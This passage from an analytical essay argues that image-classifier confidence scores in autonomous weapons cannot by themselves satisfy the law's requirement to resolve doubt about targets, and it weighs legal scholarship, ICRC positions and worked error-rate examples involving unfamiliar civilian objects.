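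Schmitt himself later argued against fixed thresholds. He and Schauss wrote that a single threshold for the required certainty does not reflect how forces choose targets, and does not properly balance military needs against humanitarian ones. They also object to "positive identification", the American term for reasonable certainty that a target is legitimate, because "positive" suggests a fixed level of certainty. A commander who counted a score of 0.95 as positive identification would be setting the kind of fixed threshold they reject.

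The legally relevant context includes things that no classifier can get from an image. Schmitt and Schauss quote ICRC guidance on the available intelligence, the urgency of the situation and the harm that a mistake would cause. They also describe law professor Geoffrey Corn's proposal to require more information before attacks on normally civilian objects than before attacks on military equipment. A score of 0.96, with other evidence, might be enough to justify attacking a vehicle in an armoured column that is firing on friendly troops, but far too low to justify attacking a lone vehicle in a wheat field.

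### Do critics ask too much of weapons?

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), Nathan Wood, a philosopher at the Hamburg University of Technology, argues that critics hold autonomous weapons to a standard that is not in the law. Wood writes that the law regulates how people use weapons and does not require the weapons to tell civilians from soldiers. A bomb cannot do so, yet its use can be lawful. Wood accepts that some anti-tank weapons may mistake farm or construction vehicles for tanks. A force might still use them lawfully near such vehicles, depending on the military need, the other weapons available and the risk to civilians.

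Wood supports this with a hypothetical attack on a command centre in a city. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside, including five to ten civilians. A drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill the soldiers, but it would also kill three to five civilians because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle. Wood argues that the attacker must choose the drone because it would do less harm. On this view, the civilians the drone shoots by mistake count as incidental harm in an attack on the building. Wood calls a core part of the article's legal argument controversial.

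Much of this is persuasive as an answer to people who want to ban every weapon that makes mistakes. But a score threshold is a rule about evidence, and Wood's argument does not require treating a high score as proof. Wood writes that in conflicts where fighters are hard to distinguish from civilians, attackers often have to withhold fire when people's status is in doubt. A cautious program would treat people as civilians until it had conclusive evidence that they were taking part in the fighting.

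The command-centre comparison also depends on knowing roughly how often the drone makes mistakes. The attacker can weigh three to five deaths against five to ten because someone has measured how often the mop problem occurs. Nobody has measured the error rate for unfamiliar objects. An attacker who relied on the familiar-object test in the earlier example would expect six civilian objects to pass when the true figure was 36. An error of that size could reverse a comparison with another weapon.

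Unlike a janitor inside a command centre, the harvester is also the only thing the weapon attacks, with no military objective beside it. Wood would probably reply that the attack is the whole deployment, which the commander directs at enemy armour in the area. Even if that is right, the commander would still have a duty to verify, and relying on a score that cannot show when it is wrong would not fulfil that duty.

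### Are people any better?

People can also be overconfident and leave known errors uncorrected. Woodcock and Dorsey write that in the Minab case, analysts had reportedly raised concerns about the school's classification years earlier, but nobody updated the data. If people reviewing the 1,000 objects approved 240 of the military ones and 35 of the civilian ones, 12.7 percent of their approvals would be civilian, slightly more than the classifier's 11.8 percent. Banning the classifier from targeting on principle could then put more civilians in danger, as Schmitt and Thurnher warn about bans on autonomous weapons.

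Such figures would be a good reason to use the classifier, but they would not make its answers certain. If a pilot says he is 98 percent sure, his commander can still ask what he saw, from how far away, and whether it could have been a tractor. A rule that accepted any score above a threshold would exempt software from such questions, although the law does not exempt the pilot. As *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (2025) notes, human certainty about targets almost always depends on intelligence analysis, in which analysts can compare several sources.

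Woodcock and Dorsey reject the comparison between people and machines as incomplete, because the two produce targeting decisions together. In their view, a program that outperforms people in a test can still make those joint decisions worse if people stop checking its output. How often this happens in targeting is unknown, but the possibility is a reason to test the software and its users together.

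Ten drones running the same network may well all make the same mistake when they see ten harvesters, but ten soldiers probably will not. A person can also say "I have no idea what that is", while an ordinary softmax classifier has no output for that answer.

### Tested systems in narrow settings

The defenders' case is strongest for tested systems with a limited job. Schmitt and Thurnher mention ship defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles, using speed and altitude limits. Wood adds that warships have no civilian counterparts they could reasonably be mistaken for, and that most autonomous weapons now in use or development attack equipment rather than people.

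The example supports them. If only 2 of the unfamiliar civilian objects were present instead of 100, and 30 percent of them passed, the civilian share would be about 2.4 percent, close to the 2.2 percent that the test predicted. The score would then mean nearly what it appears to mean. Limits on time and place, like those Trumbull proposes to keep a drone away from school buses, can bring a force closer to those conditions.

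Here the score has become trustworthy because the force has controlled or surveyed the area. The approval should therefore cover the system in that setting and expire when the setting changes, for example if refugees arrive on tractors or an armed group starts using fishing boats as weapons. A rule based only on a score of 0.95 would still apply after either change.

Wood similarly argues in an earlier essay, *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, that one general reliability figure can give people false confidence, because reliability depends on the place, the conditions and the user. Wood's example is a rifle, which jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and which a trained marine can keep working better than a novice. A confidence score is even more limited than such a figure, since it describes one image and contains no information about whether the classifier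 suits the place.

### Rules that would use the score differently

A force could treat the score as one piece of evidence. Its strength depends on how much more often military objects pass than civilian ones. In the example, 90 percent of military objects and about 5 percent of civilian objects pass, so passing is about 17.5 times as likely for a military object. The ratio would be 90 to 1 on the familiar objects alone, so the engineers' test greatly overstates the strength of the evidence.

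Staff can combine this ratio with what they know about the area. If only 30 of the 1,000 objects were military and the civilian ones were the same mixture as before, 35 percent of those that passed would be military. The score would be the same in both places, but an attack based on it would be far harder to justify in the second. This approach is weak because it relies on people to do the weighing, and staff who have 20 seconds per target may look only at the score.

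A required check for unfamiliar inputs depends less on people's patience. A warning should create doubt that someone has to resolve, but the absence of a warning should not remove doubt, because detectors miss many objects that resemble known ones. Otherwise, the check would become a second score threshold with the same fault as the first.

A second source helps most if it fails for different reasons than the classifier. Suppose an infrared camera or a human observer confirms 80 percent of the military objects and wrongly confirms 10 percent of the civilian ones, regardless of the classifier's output. The force attacks only when the sources agree. The table uses the original threshold and the detector that stops 24 of the 30 unfamiliar objects. Some entries are fractions because they are averages.

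| Required before an attack | Military objects attacked | Civilian objects attacked | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 270 | 36 | 11.8% |
| High score, no warning | 270 | 12 | 4.3% |
| High score, second source agrees | 216 | 3.6 | 1.6% |
| All three | 216 | 1.2 | 0.6% |

These results depend heavily on the second source being independent. If it wrongly confirmed 80 percent of the civilian objects that had passed, the civilian share in the third row would be 11.8 percent, no better than with the score alone. This could happen if the second source were another network trained on the same pictures, or an observer who had already seen the label "tank, 0.98". The observer should therefore look at the object before seeing the label.

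A map of schools, farms and other civilian sites can also serve as a second source. Shoker and Dorsey report the Pentagon's claim that its civilian-protection centre has developed a "civilian environment layer" for the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon also says that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 percent in an army exercise. Nobody has independently verified these claims, and Shoker and Dorsey note that faster validation is not necessarily more accurate. The centre's staff shrank from roughly 40 to nine during 2025. An old map could also lead to the same mistake as in Minab.

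In the example, holding fire when the sources disagree would spare 54 military objects that the classifier found, and some of them might later kill soldiers or civilians. According to Schmitt and Schauss, Britain holds that the rule on doubt does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. A workable rule would therefore have to let commanders act on less information when their troops are under attack. They would have to justify this by the danger, because the score would be no more reliable than before.

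The best rule is probably to treat a high score as evidence, but never as proof that there is no doubt. If the detector gave a warning or sources disagreed, forces would hold fire until someone had resolved the problem, except in urgent defence. An autonomous weapon with no link to a person would in that case have to break off the attack. This would make some of these weapons much less useful, and their supporters would object strongly.

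### Positions taken in 2025 and 2026

Recent statements by states, the ICRC and lawyers mostly concern the wider use of artificial intelligence in targeting. Of the statements considered here, Human Rights Watch's June 2026 briefing comes closest to addressing a score-threshold rule. In it, Human Rights Watch warns that protection for civilians will weaken if states treat "probabilistic outputs as substitutes for legal assessment", and calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states put safeguards in place. The moratorium would go considerably further than rejecting a score-threshold rule, since it could also stop a force from using a classifier to find targets for people to check.

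The ICRC takes a less restrictive view of such tools. In a submission to the United Nations, it said that the people who plan, decide on or carry out attacks must determine whether those attacks are lawful, and that the law binds these people rather than the system. It added that decision-support systems may help reduce civilian harm if people design and use them properly. On this view, people could use a score as evidence but could hardly let it make the legal determination.

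Two posts on the ICRC's law and policy blog discuss decisions made long before an attack. One of them, *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025), describes a system that looks for temporary command centres. If its training data do not sufficiently reflect local religious or cultural practices, the system may mistake a peaceful gathering for enemy activity. This is the same kind of error as in the harvester example, but it is more serious because the system misidentifies people rather than a machine.

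According to ICRC's *Collaboration without over-reliance* (2026), many states agree that choices about training data and object classification methods affect whether a military can use a system lawfully. It warns that states may then trust their suppliers too much. Trusting a threshold chosen by a supplier would be a clear example, because even a supplier that knows the network well may not know the villages the drone will fly over.

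Some legal scholars worry more generally about relying on numbers in targeting. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* traces this reliance from the Vietnam War to current decision-support systems, mainly in connection with proportionality. *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025), a chapter published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that the use of artificial intelligence is making the law of targeting itself more mechanical and objective. A score-threshold rule would be an extreme case of this, because it would replace a judgement about doubt with a comparison of two numbers.

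Governments have discussed these issues without settling them. A General Assembly resolution of December 2025 led to informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva the following June. ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026) reported that the UN and the ICRC renewed their joint call in August 2026 for bans and restrictions on autonomous weapons, but not a blanket ban. A Pentagon directive that Trumbull quotes requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

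Shoker and Dorsey want states to prove before deployment that their targeting systems can operate within the law, instead of leaving others to find evidence of harm afterwards. For an image classifier, that proof would have to include its scores on local civilian objects that were not in its training data. These tests cost little compared with the weapons, and a force that has not run them has little basis for saying what a score of 0.98 means where it plans to attack.
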